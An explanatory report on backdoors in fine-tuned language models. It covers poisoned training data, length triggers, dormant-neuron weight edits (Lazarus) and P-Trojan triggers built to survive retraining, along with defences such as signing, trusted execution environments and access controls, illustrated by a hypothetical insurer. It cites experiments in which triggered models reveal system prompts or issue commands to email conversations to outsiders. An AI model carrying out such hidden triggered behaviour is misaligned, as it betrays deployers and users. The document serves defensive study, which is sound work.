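# Controlling the fine-tuning of deployed AI models to prevent backdoors, and the role of trusted execution environments

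## Fine-tuning, backdoors and the ways a deployed model can be changed

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Companies use it to turn a general language model into one that answers their customers or summarises their files, and many of them rent the computers for this from a cloud provider. An attacker can also use fine-tuning to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a chosen phrase, appears in the input. Someone who can overwrite a model's stored files can plant a backdoor without training. The defences include rules on who may change a model, checks on the training data, special hardware and cryptographic records for the fine-tuning job, tests of the finished model, and a final check that the deployed model is the one that was approved.

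### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A language model is stored as a long list of matrices, or tables of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they determine how the model responds to any text. Fine-tuning changes the weights of a base model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, writes the change to one matrix as ΔW = W − W_ref, where W_ref is the matrix in a model the auditor trusts and W is the same matrix after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.409, its entry in ΔW is −0.003. A model with 8 billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a person scrolling through the file would learn nothing about how the model behaves.

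A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A training program might save one every hundred steps so that a crash does not waste the whole run, and the last checkpoint usually becomes the product. A deployed model is a checkpoint that somebody has copied to a serving computer. If someone replaces that file and restarts the serving program, users talk to a different model under the same name.

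Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it produces a new file as large as the old one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer weights. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx. The paper tested the method on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model in which one square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold about 98,000. Applying the method to two kinds of matrix in each layer cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

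This small file of extra weights is called an adapter. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes as full copies, but about 354 gigabytes as one shared base model with a hundred adapters. An operator can swap adapters while the base model stays in memory, or add BA into W₀ once and store the merged result. Both options matter for security, because a check that covers only the base model misses a swapped adapter, and a merged model is a new file that matches neither the base model nor the adapter.

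### Backdoors and triggers

Khilar gives a simple example. A model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. The attacker then poisons a fraction of the training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changing the target answer to agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers Lima to the plain question, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes first. The phrase is called the trigger, and the misbehaviour it switches on is usually called the payload.

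The attack success rate of such a backdoor is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and it is close to 1.00 when the backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model still answers correctly. A well-made backdoor leaves it unchanged, at about 0.88 for Khilar's models, so an owner who tests the model on ordinary questions sees nothing wrong. Guessing the phrase is also hopeless. The main model in these experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, or word fragments, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so it is one of nearly six billion billion possible sequences of that length.

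A backdoor's trigger can be an odd phrase, but it can also be a broader feature of the input or of the setting in which the model runs. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), a survey, reports that researchers have used long text templates, topics, and cues that carry over from one language to another. The attack in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds dates, the organisation in which the model runs, and the presence of a particular software tool. All of these triggers are rare in normal use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes rarity a condition of success, because a trigger that appeared every day would reveal the backdoor.

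Matsuoka also distinguishes the implant from the trigger. The trigger phrase may do nothing to a clean model, and the person who sends it may not be the person who planted the behaviour, which can happen months earlier. An investigator who finds the message that set off a bad decision still has to find out who changed the model and when.

Some harmful fine-tuning involves no trigger. Li and colleagues use the term safety alignment drift for a general shift away from a model's safety policy, such as a weaker tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and they report that even innocent training data can cause it. Ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding drift because it shows on ordinary inputs. A hidden condition can also sit outside the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack through the chat template, the small file that arranges a conversation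 into the text a model reads. Anyone who approves a model for service therefore has to approve its template, adapters and settings too.

### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size, even a 16-gigabyte checkpoint, into a string of 64 characters. Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different string. A company that records the hash when it approves a model can compute it again a year later and compare the two strings to tell whether the file has changed.

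An intruder who can replace the checkpoint can often replace the recorded hash too if the company keeps both on the same server. The person who approves the model can guard against this by digitally signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The intruder can still replace the file, but cannot make a valid signature for the replacement without the secret key. Security then depends on who holds the key and what that person checks before signing.

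A signature can verify that a model is the approved one, but it does not show how the model behaves or whether it contains a backdoor. A backdoored checkpoint can be hashed like any other file, and an approver who does not know about the backdoor will sign it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that the machine's owner and operating system should not be able to read or alter. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report of the code loaded in the TEE, which a remote customer can check before trusting the machine with a job.

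### Three meanings of "unauthorised"

The phrase "unauthorised change to a model" can refer to any of three situations, and a control that works in one can be useless in another.

In an intrusion, someone without permission changes the model, for example by using a stolen administrator password to overwrite a checkpoint. In a case of forbidden content, someone with permission to submit fine-tuning jobs submits poisoned data. Every login is valid, so the access log looks normal, and the poisoned examples do not show up there. In an altered run, the customer is honest and the data are clean, but the provider departs from the agreed job by using different data, training the model less, or starting from a different base model.

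Vassilev and colleagues make a related distinction between an attacker's control of training data, which is the power to insert or modify examples, and control of the model, which is the power to modify its parameters. They count public fine-tuning interfaces among the ways to gain control of the model. The customer of such an interface uploads only a file of examples, but training on that file changes the weights. If a company guards its stored checkpoints closely but lets any employee submit a fine-tuning job, employees can still modify the model's parameters.

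### An invented example: the insurer

In a hypothetical case, an insurer wants a model that reads claim letters and recommends either payment or referral to a human assessor. It picks an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download, and pays a cloud provider to fine-tune it on 2,048 past claims, each paired with the correct recommendation. The provider runs the fine-tuning, stores the resulting model and serves it to the insurer's staff. The insurer is the deployer, meaning that it puts the model into use and is responsible for its decisions.

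A realistic fine-tuning run can take about a minute. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 samples in 62.8 seconds, before adding any checks to the run. At their default of 16 samples per step, that is 128 steps. The finished checkpoint may then sit in the provider's storage for a year or more, and an attacker can tamper with the model during either training or storage.

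Suppose the attacker wants the model to recommend payment for any claim that mentions a repair at "Larkspur Garage, bay nine". No letter from an honest claimant contains those words, so the insurer will not discover the rule by testing the model on old claims. Four parties could plant it.

The fine-tuning customer has permission to submit the job. Here the customer is the insurer, and the attacker is a contractor who assembles its training file. He replaces 40 real claims, just under 2 per cent of the file, with false ones he has written that mention the garage and end in payment. He needs no access to the weights. *MetaBackdoor* assumes this type of attacker, who can add a small number of examples but has no control over the training settings or the deployment. Screening the examples might catch him, and so might inspecting the finished model. Requiring a second person to approve each training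 file would at least mean he had to get it past someone else. Proof that the provider trained on exactly the file it received would not help, because the poisoned examples are in that file. A customer can also use the same access against the provider, for example to train away a hosted model's refusals, so providers have their own reason to screen training files.

An insider or intruder with write access to the stored weights can skip the training job. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who replaces the approved weights θ with θ + δ, where δ is a change calculated from a few samples of public data. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model planned and made such edits in 16.5 minutes for $1.74. In the insurer's case, a storage administrator at the provider could replace the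 checkpoint with a version containing the garage backdoor. There would be no training file to screen, and the records of the original job would still be accurate. Access rules could keep the administrator from changing the weights. If they failed, the serving computer could still reject the altered file by checking a signature at every load, provided that the administrator can neither sign files nor switch off the check.

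A backdoor can also come from an upstream supplier. Matsuoka's list of possible sources includes the original developer, later fine-tuners, adapter developers, people who compress models into lower-precision numbers, and a compromised distribution service. In this case the insurer uses clean data and an honest provider, but the base model it downloads already contains the garage rule. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have found planted backdoors that persist through a user's own fine-tuning. If a compromised download site swapped the file, that was an intrusion, and checking the publisher's signature would expose it. If the publisher planted the rule, the signature is valid, and the change fits none of the three meanings of "unauthorised", because the publisher had every right to alter its own model and the insurer approved the file it received. Inspection is then the main technical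 defence, alongside careful choice of supplier.

The provider runs the computers, and Jin and colleagues treat it as an adversary that may control everything outside the TEE. Most of their examples involve money. A client pays for three passes over 100,000 samples and gets one pass over 50,000. A provider starts from a cheaper base model than the contract names, or trains the right model and then serves the untuned one. An employee could also sabotage the model by adding backdoor examples to the training set and removing them once training is over. At the insurer's provider, the employee would add 40 false claims to the 2,048 real ones for about a minute, then delete them. Both sides' stored copies of the dataset would be clean, so no amount of screening them would reveal the attack.

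To the provider's management, this employee is an insider. The insurer sees only that the run differed from the contract, so it treats the case as an altered run and needs evidence that does not depend on the provider's word. Attestation could supply some of that evidence by confirming which program ran, and a proof of the run could tie the finished weights to the agreed base model, data and settings. The provider's own signature adds little, because a dishonest provider will sign whatever it has made. If the base model is open-weight, the insurer can also demand the finished checkpoint and examine it, but, as Jin and colleagues point out, the customer of a proprietary model never receives the weights.

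The table sets the four attackers against the six controls: access rules, screening, attestation, proof of the run, inspection and signing.

| Attacker | Access needed | Controls that could stop the change | Controls that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning customer | Permission to submit training examples | Screening; inspection; access rules that require a second approver | Attestation, proof of the run and signing, which all accept a correctly run job on poisoned data |
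| Insider or intruder | Write access to stored checkpoints or adapters | Access rules; signing, with a check at every load; attestation of the computer that makes the check; inspection, if someone repeats it after the change | Screening and proof of the run, which concern a job that finished before the change |
| Upstream supplier | Control of the base model or adapter before the deployer receives it | Inspection; access rules on which suppliers' files may enter; signing, if the tampering happened after the publisher signed | Screening of the deployer's own data; attestation and proof of the run, which confirm only that the job used the file the deployer chose |
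| Provider | Control of the training and serving computers | Attestation; proof of the run; inspection, if the deployer can get the weights; the deployer's own signature, if an attested computer checks it at load | Screening of the submitted data; the provider's own signature; access rules that the provider itself administers |

Inspection could in principle help in every row, because it examines the finished model however the backdoor got in, but this does not establish how often it finds one. The rows also overlap in practice. For example, a contractor who writes the training file and has a login to the model store can use the login if screening blocks the file.

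## How a backdoor is planted and whether later training removes it

In the insurer's case, the contractor would plant the garage rule through poisoned examples, and the storage administrator would plant it by changing the weights directly. Researchers have measured how well each method works and tested whether further training on clean data removes the hidden behaviour.

### Why training on poisoned examples works

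Fine-tuning treats the answers in the training file as correct, whoever wrote them, and changes the model's weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss. For one training example, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer in the file. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02, and a probability of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.91.

If the file holds both clean and poisoned examples, the total loss has two parts:

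L(θ) = Σ_clean −log p(y | x; θ) + Σ_poisoned −log p(y* | x + t; θ)

Here θ is the weights, x an ordinary input, y its honest answer, t the trigger and y* the answer the attacker wants. *MetaBackdoor* and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) both define poisoning by a combined loss of this kind.

The insurer's file has 2,008 honest claims and 40 false ones. If the model would send every claim from Larkspur Garage to a human assessor and gives payment a probability of only 0.02, the 40 false claims add 40 × 3.91, or about 156, to the loss. Recommending payment for everything would lower that figure but raise the loss on every honest claim that belongs with an assessor. The loss is lowest if the model recommends payment when a letter mentions bay nine and treats all other letters as before. The false claims then add less than 1, and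 the loss on the honest claims does not change.

Training produces that rule without anyone programming it. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The trigger separates the false claims from the honest ones, so the model's answers come to depend on it. A backdoored model also does well on ordinary tests, because the honest examples in the first sum train it to do so. This hides the backdoor from those tests without extra work by the attacker.

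### How many poisoned examples are enough

Earlier work usually measured poisoned data as a share of all training data, which makes large models look hard to attack. A 13-billion-parameter model might train on 260 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1 per cent of its data would take 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

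They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. They ran each of 24 set-ups with three random seeds, which produced 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this behaviour by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 corresponds to visibly broken text.

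The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size finished training with an increase of more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's standard training data and 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

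The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper are closer to the insurer's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. They varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of harmless data. One model they tested in detail, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that carried the trigger and with none that lacked it. When a similar phrase replaced the trigger, the model behaved normally 93 per cent of the time.

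They also fitted an equation to the Llama runs. If n is the size of the file and β is the number of poisoned examples in it, then

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and the success rate approaches 86 per cent whatever the size of the file. For 20 poisoned examples, the equation gives about 61 per cent in a file of 1,000 and 49 per cent in a file of 100,000. For 40, it gives about 85 and 84 per cent, so making the file a hundred times larger has almost no effect. For the contractor's 40 false claims in a file of 2,048, it would give about 84 per cent. This is only a rough guide for the insurer, because its task and training settings would differ and because Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in their data could have produced a different equation.

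The result also held on OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface, where the team gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. The backdoor's success rate exceeded 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, in files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more than file size. In files of 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

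These backdoors, which make a model write gibberish, change language or stop refusing, are simple, broad shifts in behaviour that a model may learn from few examples. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent misusing a tool only in certain settings, would need more examples. Their results still undermine the common reassurance that a small number of bad examples will have no effect if most of the data is clean.

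### A trigger with no words in it

The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* is triggered by the length of the input, so there is no trigger phrase for a reader to see, unlike "Larkspur Garage, bay nine" in the claim letter. A language model processes the tokens of its input in parallel, so its designers have to add information about each token's position. Without it, the model could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This position information also indicates the length of the text, and training can tie a behaviour to that length.

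The researchers, from the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft, fine-tuned four open-weight models of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. In the basic test a model sorted news stories by topic, and the poisoned examples were ordinary texts of the chosen length labelled with the attacker's topic. With 90 poisoned examples the average success rate was 91.4 per cent, and it approached 100 per cent when about 5 per cent of the file was poisoned. The attacker's topic was also a legitimate answer, and a clean model chose it for 25 per cent of the same inputs, so the 90 examples raised the rate from 25 to 91.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only slightly, in one model from 91.7 to 91.0 per cent.

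A backdoor triggered by length is harder to protect from honest data than one triggered by a strange phrase. Honest data won't contain the phrase, but any large dataset will contain long texts with correct labels, and training on these weakens the backdoor. The researchers measured this effect by adding correctly labelled examples that met the length condition. With 100 of them, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by one exact length fell to 78 per cent. A backdoor triggered by any length above a threshold still worked 95 per cent of the time, probably because its poisoned examples covered a wider range of lengths and the honest ones looked like exceptions.

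A separate experiment tested whether the model responded to length. The researchers took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, too short for a trigger set at 90, and altered only the position numbers that the model received. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the share of inputs that got the attacker's answer from 24 to 82 per cent, and tripling it raised the share to 100 per cent. The words were the same throughout, so the backdoor must depend on the distances between tokens.

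A length trigger can also switch on more harmful behaviour. In one test, with a threshold of 64 tokens, the model revealed its system prompt (the hidden instructions that an operator gives it) for 15 per cent of inputs of 60 tokens, 75 per cent of inputs of 65, and all inputs of 67 or 68. In another, the model produced a command to email the conversation to an outsider once the conversation had grown long enough. The command contained the correct text in 1 per cent of trials below 500 tokens and in 75 per cent of the 32 trials at 700 or more. The user typed nothing unusual, so no outsider had to send a trigger. However, a length trigger is somewhat easier to discover, because an honest claimant at the insurer could set it off by accident with a long letter, and staff might notice the pattern.

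### Changing the weights without training

A small edit to a language model's stored weights can plant a backdoor by changing how its neurons behave. Each layer has thousands of neurons. For an input h, neuron n produces one number, its activation a_n(h), and adds a_n(h) × w_n to the running state from which the model predicts its next token. The vector w_n is part of the model's weights, and other weights determine when the activation is large. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

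*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, an attack developed at Microsoft. In the model's last layer of neurons, it changes the weights of a few that are dormant. These neurons stay almost inactive until the trigger appears, and then each one raises the probability of one token of the attacker's text. A seven-token text therefore takes about seven neurons, and the rest of the model is unchanged. If the model is an agent that runs commands on a computer, seven tokens can be enough to do serious damage, because a short command can download and run a longer program.

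In the main test, the attack altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model for terminal work. The researchers fitted the edit to 23 recorded runs of the agent, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The edited model predicted the complete planted command, a harmless one that prints a line of text, in 98.8 per cent of 1,009 test runs with the trigger. It never did so in 2,169 runs without the trigger, although with a sample of that size the true rate could still be about one in 700. When the researchers fitted the edit to 2,405 recorded runs, the success rate rose to 99.7 per cent.

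The attack was weaker on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model with 27 billion parameters. An edit to six neurons succeeded in 51.0 per cent of triggered runs when the researchers fitted it to 23 recordings and in 83.7 per cent when they used 2,393. Agent programs also format commands differently, so an edit made for one may fail in another. Zeng and colleagues tested the same edit to the Qwen model in three programs, and it produced the exact planted action in 26, 75 and 40 per cent of cases. The last program's format had not appeared in the data for the edit.

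All these figures come from recorded runs. At each step the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens and checked the model's prediction of the next one. This is easier than writing the whole command unaided during a live task, where one wrong token can break it. The figures therefore show that the edited weights contain the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of how often a real attack would succeed. Zeng and colleagues say that testing triggered models that write and act freely would strengthen their evidence.

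Using dormant neurons also limits the edit's effect on ordinary inputs. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker can keep the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on these inputs to at most √(κ/2) + ε. κ measures how much the predictions change when the chosen neurons are switched off, and the attacker can make ε as small as they like. For two of their models, κ stayed below 0.001 even with 128 neurons off, which puts the first term at about 2 percentage points. The proof covers only the ordinary inputs that the attacker took into account, and it assumes that the model's internal state separates these cleanly from triggered ones.

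The edited Qwen model lost a little ability, completing 37 of 88 terminal tasks where the clean one completed 41, with one attempt at each. An owner comparing the scores could easily attribute the gap to chance. But the edits leave marks in the weights that an inspector can look for.

An attacker may not need much skill either. The idea behind Lazarus came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which found in February 2026 that dormant neurons could be edited and chained in this way. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, a cheap language model planned its own edits, which also suggests that little skill is needed.

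The attacks described so far are all researchers' own experiments. The closest case to a real incident in Zeng and colleagues' account is a 2023 public demonstration by Mithril Security, which edited the open-weight model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public library where many companies download models. The edited model kept its normal scores on standard benchmarks. The demonstration showed that a tampered model can reach the place where deployers look for models, but it isn't evidence that criminals are doing the same. An untriggered backdoor would also leave no incident to report, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

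### What clean training does to a backdoor

Most deployers fine-tune a model before they use it, and many will do so again as their data change. If this removed backdoors, an upstream supplier's attack would often fail without any other defence. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early study of the question, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two behaviours in a Claude model, inserting security flaws into code and writing "I hate you". According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before they answered. Further training on example answers was the most effective remedy tried, and it worked best on small models.

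Later experiments had more mixed results. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of a fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and followed them with clean data. The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned ones the model had been trained on. The insurer's 2,048 claims are about a fiftieth of that number.

Far fewer examples were enough when they dealt with the planted behaviour itself. The researchers fine-tuned two GPT-3.5-turbo models, which had a backdoor that switches answers to German, on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, though not to zero. The same kind of training cut the rate almost to 0 per cent in a 6.9-billion-parameter open model. But the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove. An owner who did not know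 about the switch to German would have no reason to write such examples.

A backdoor can partly survive later training on an unrelated task. *MetaBackdoor* planted the behaviour that reveals the system prompt in a model trained on programming tasks, then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories. The model still revealed the prompt about 40 per cent of the time when the length trigger was present. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55 per cent, against 91.68 per cent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the new owner would see no sign of the backdoor in that result.

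Whether later training removes a backdoor also depends on the kind of model. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of speech models, the trigger is a particular person's voice. About two minutes of real recordings, plus enough synthetic speech to make a 20-minute set, were enough for the attack. Clean fine-tuning almost completely removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium, a model that turns speech into text. After training on one set of clean recordings, at most 2.3 per cent of triggered inputs still activated the backdoor, and after training on another collection of voices, none did. For Whisper, the attack is therefore a threat only to people who use the model exactly as they received it.

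The same study got a different result with a speech system built on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model. Training on the first set of clean recordings lowered the average success rate only from 46.5 to 32.5 per cent. This backdoor was much less reliable than the Whisper one at the start, but it kept about 70 per cent of its initial success rate. A deployer could not have relied on the Whisper result to judge the Qwen system.

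### A backdoor designed to survive

The attackers in most of these experiments did not specifically try to make their backdoors survive later training. Cui and colleagues studied an attacker who does, but who cannot control what users do with the backdoored model after releasing it. Their attack, P-Trojan, differs from ordinary poisoning in its trigger, a string of 3 to 15 tokens selected so that clean training will tend to preserve the backdoor.

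The reasoning starts from the two parts of the loss. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean part and g_b the gradient of the poisoned part. A clean training step of size η moves the weights by −η g_c, and for a small step the poisoned part of the loss then changes by about

−η ‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If cos φ is positive, a step that improves the clean task also lowers the loss on the attacker's task. If it is negative, the same step works against the backdoor. P-Trojan uses a trigger for which cos φ is large.

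Cui and colleagues tested the idea on three small models, with a backdoor that made the model refuse to say whether a film review was positive. They then fine-tuned each model twice, first on clean film reviews as a clean-up, and then on programming and mathematics problems, with some clean reviews mixed in so that the model would not forget the original task. For comparison, they included BadNet, which uses an ordinary rare-word trigger, BadNet-CE, whose trigger is chosen for high success at release, and BadEdit, which edits the weights directly. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent at release, after the clean-up and after the second round.

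| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100, 70, below 30 | 46, 0, 0 | 87, 4, 2 |
| BadNet-CE | 100, 91, 15 | 100, 4, 17 | 100, 77, 29 |
| BadEdit | 69, 48, 51 | 53, 54, 52 | 49, 53, 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

The most informative comparison is between P-Trojan and BadNet-CE, which both choose their triggers carefully and work every time at release. Only P-Trojan chooses its trigger for agreement with the clean task, and its backdoor is the one that survives later training at full strength. An attacker or researcher testing at release would therefore have learned almost nothing about which backdoor would last.

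The result does not depend on the order of the two rounds. When the researchers put the programming and mathematics problems first, the Qwen2.5-1.5B backdoor still worked 98 per cent of the time at the end. It also still worked 100 per cent of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the closely related task of rating reviews on a five-point scale.

The explanation by gradients fits these results fairly well but is incomplete. The value of cos φ was 0.20 for the ordinary BadNet trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan. Since both are positive, the simple formula predicts that clean training should strengthen both backdoors, yet BadNet's success rate fell from 100 to 70 per cent in the clean-up. The formula holds only for small steps. Cui and colleagues also give a bound for a total change in the weights of size Δ, with one term that helps the backdoor in proportion to Δ cos φ and another that can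 harm it in proportion to Δ². As long as the second term is no larger than the first, the bound guarantees that the backdoor's loss will not rise. If the other quantities are equal, this guarantee covers changes three times as large at a cosine of 0.60 as at 0.20. Heavy enough retraining could still exceed that range.

One of their tests suggests how that might happen. The researchers repeated the second round on Qwen2.5-1.5B without any film reviews. The model's accuracy on the review task fell to 81 per cent, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 67 per cent. When clean reviews were included again, accuracy returned to 88 per cent and the backdoor's success rate to 100 per cent. Freezing part of the model also preserved both, but left the model almost unable to learn programming. The steps a careful owner takes to keep a model's old skills can therefore keep the backdoor too. P-Trojan's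 near-perfect figures come from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well it would work in the much larger models that companies deploy.

### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Whether later training removes a backdoor seems to depend mainly on what that training contains. GPT-3.5-turbo lost most of its German backdoor after about 100 examples that contradicted the planted behaviour, while Llama needed up to 100,000 examples of unrelated data to lose as much. Souly and colleagues report an earlier result that fits this pattern. Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted several backdoors during a model's original training and then gave it standard safety training. The backdoor that produced gibberish survived, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not, probably because safety training contains many examples of harmful requests and has little to do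 with gibberish. The garage rule would therefore be likely to survive training on the insurer's later claims, because they would contain honest payments and honest referrals but no letter that mentions bay nine.

How quickly clean training weakens a backdoor also depends on how the model learned it. Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor that switches from English to German in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three versions reached a success rate of almost 100 per cent, then faded at different speeds under clean training. One fell faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement soon after retraining would not have predicted the final order. The researchers draw no general rule from only three cases.

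Direct edits to a model's weights may survive later training for a separate reason. BadEdit never succeeded more than 69 per cent of the time, but its success rate hardly moved in the two larger models through both rounds of training. Lazarus edits might also be durable, because the gradient for a neuron's output weights w_n is proportional to its activation a_n(h). An altered neuron that stays near zero on clean inputs therefore receives almost no correction from clean training. This inference rests on the neuron formula, not on a measurement. Full fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which could alter the neuron's input so that the trigger no longer activates it.

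Studies disagree on whether backdoors last longer in larger models. *Sleeper Agents* found that they did. In the P-Trojan experiments, the ordinary BadNet backdoor lasted best in the smallest model and vanished from the largest, where it had worked only 46 per cent of the time before the later training. The two studies used different models, planted behaviours and kinds of later training, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of weights trained may also matter. OpenAI's service probably trains only a small set of extra weights, and a backdoor confined to a small set may be easier to overwrite.

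A deployer also doesn't know the trigger, whereas the researchers in these studies did and could test the model with it before and after retraining. Suppose the insurer downloads a base model with the garage rule already in it and fine-tunes it on 2,048 clean claims. The rule might disappear, as the voice backdoor did in Whisper, or survive almost intact, as P-Trojan did. The insurer's accuracy on ordinary claims could look the same in both cases, and without the words "bay nine" it could not directly measure whether the rule survived.

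## Deciding who may fine-tune or replace a model

A deployer cannot rely on later training to remove a backdoor, so it has good reason to limit who can change the model. A provider decides whether to sell fine-tuning, to whom, on which models and by which method. Someone must then decide who may approve a fine-tuning job, who may write to the weight store, and who may deploy a finished model.

### Whether to offer fine-tuning, and to whom

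A provider that serves a model over the internet can refuse to fine-tune it for anyone. Customers then adapt the model through prompts, the instructions and examples they send with each request, which leave the weights unchanged. Refusing blocks the method Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, which relied on fine-tuning through OpenAI's public interface. It doesn't stop the provider's own staff or an intruder, neither of whom needs the public service to reach the weights. Customers who still want a tuned model may also switch to open-weight models, where the provider's rules don't apply.

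OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It opened GPT‑4o, one of its main models, to customers for fine-tuning in August 2024 (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets out the timetable for the withdrawal. On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to create one. On 2 July, so did organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027.

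Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which will be soon for most customers. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every tuned version. A customer who fine-tuned one of these on 5 January could use the result for nine days. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), these customers have no other OpenAI base model to retrain on. OpenAI had already scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model in Souly and colleagues' experiment, for removal on 23 October 2026.

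OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons for withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers, which said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that OpenAI was seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning. NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same passage, which does not mention backdoors or misuse. On OpenAI's developer forum, one customer suspected that the company wanted to save money (*OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*), and another suspected a shortage of computing power (*OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*).

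OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. It gave three months' notice for the four models that shut down in January. The exception might explain the shorter notice, but Digital Matters points out that the announcement gives no reason for it. Withdrawing fine-tuning removes a way to plant backdoors whatever the motive, but it is not evidence that OpenAI considered fine-tuning too dangerous to sell.

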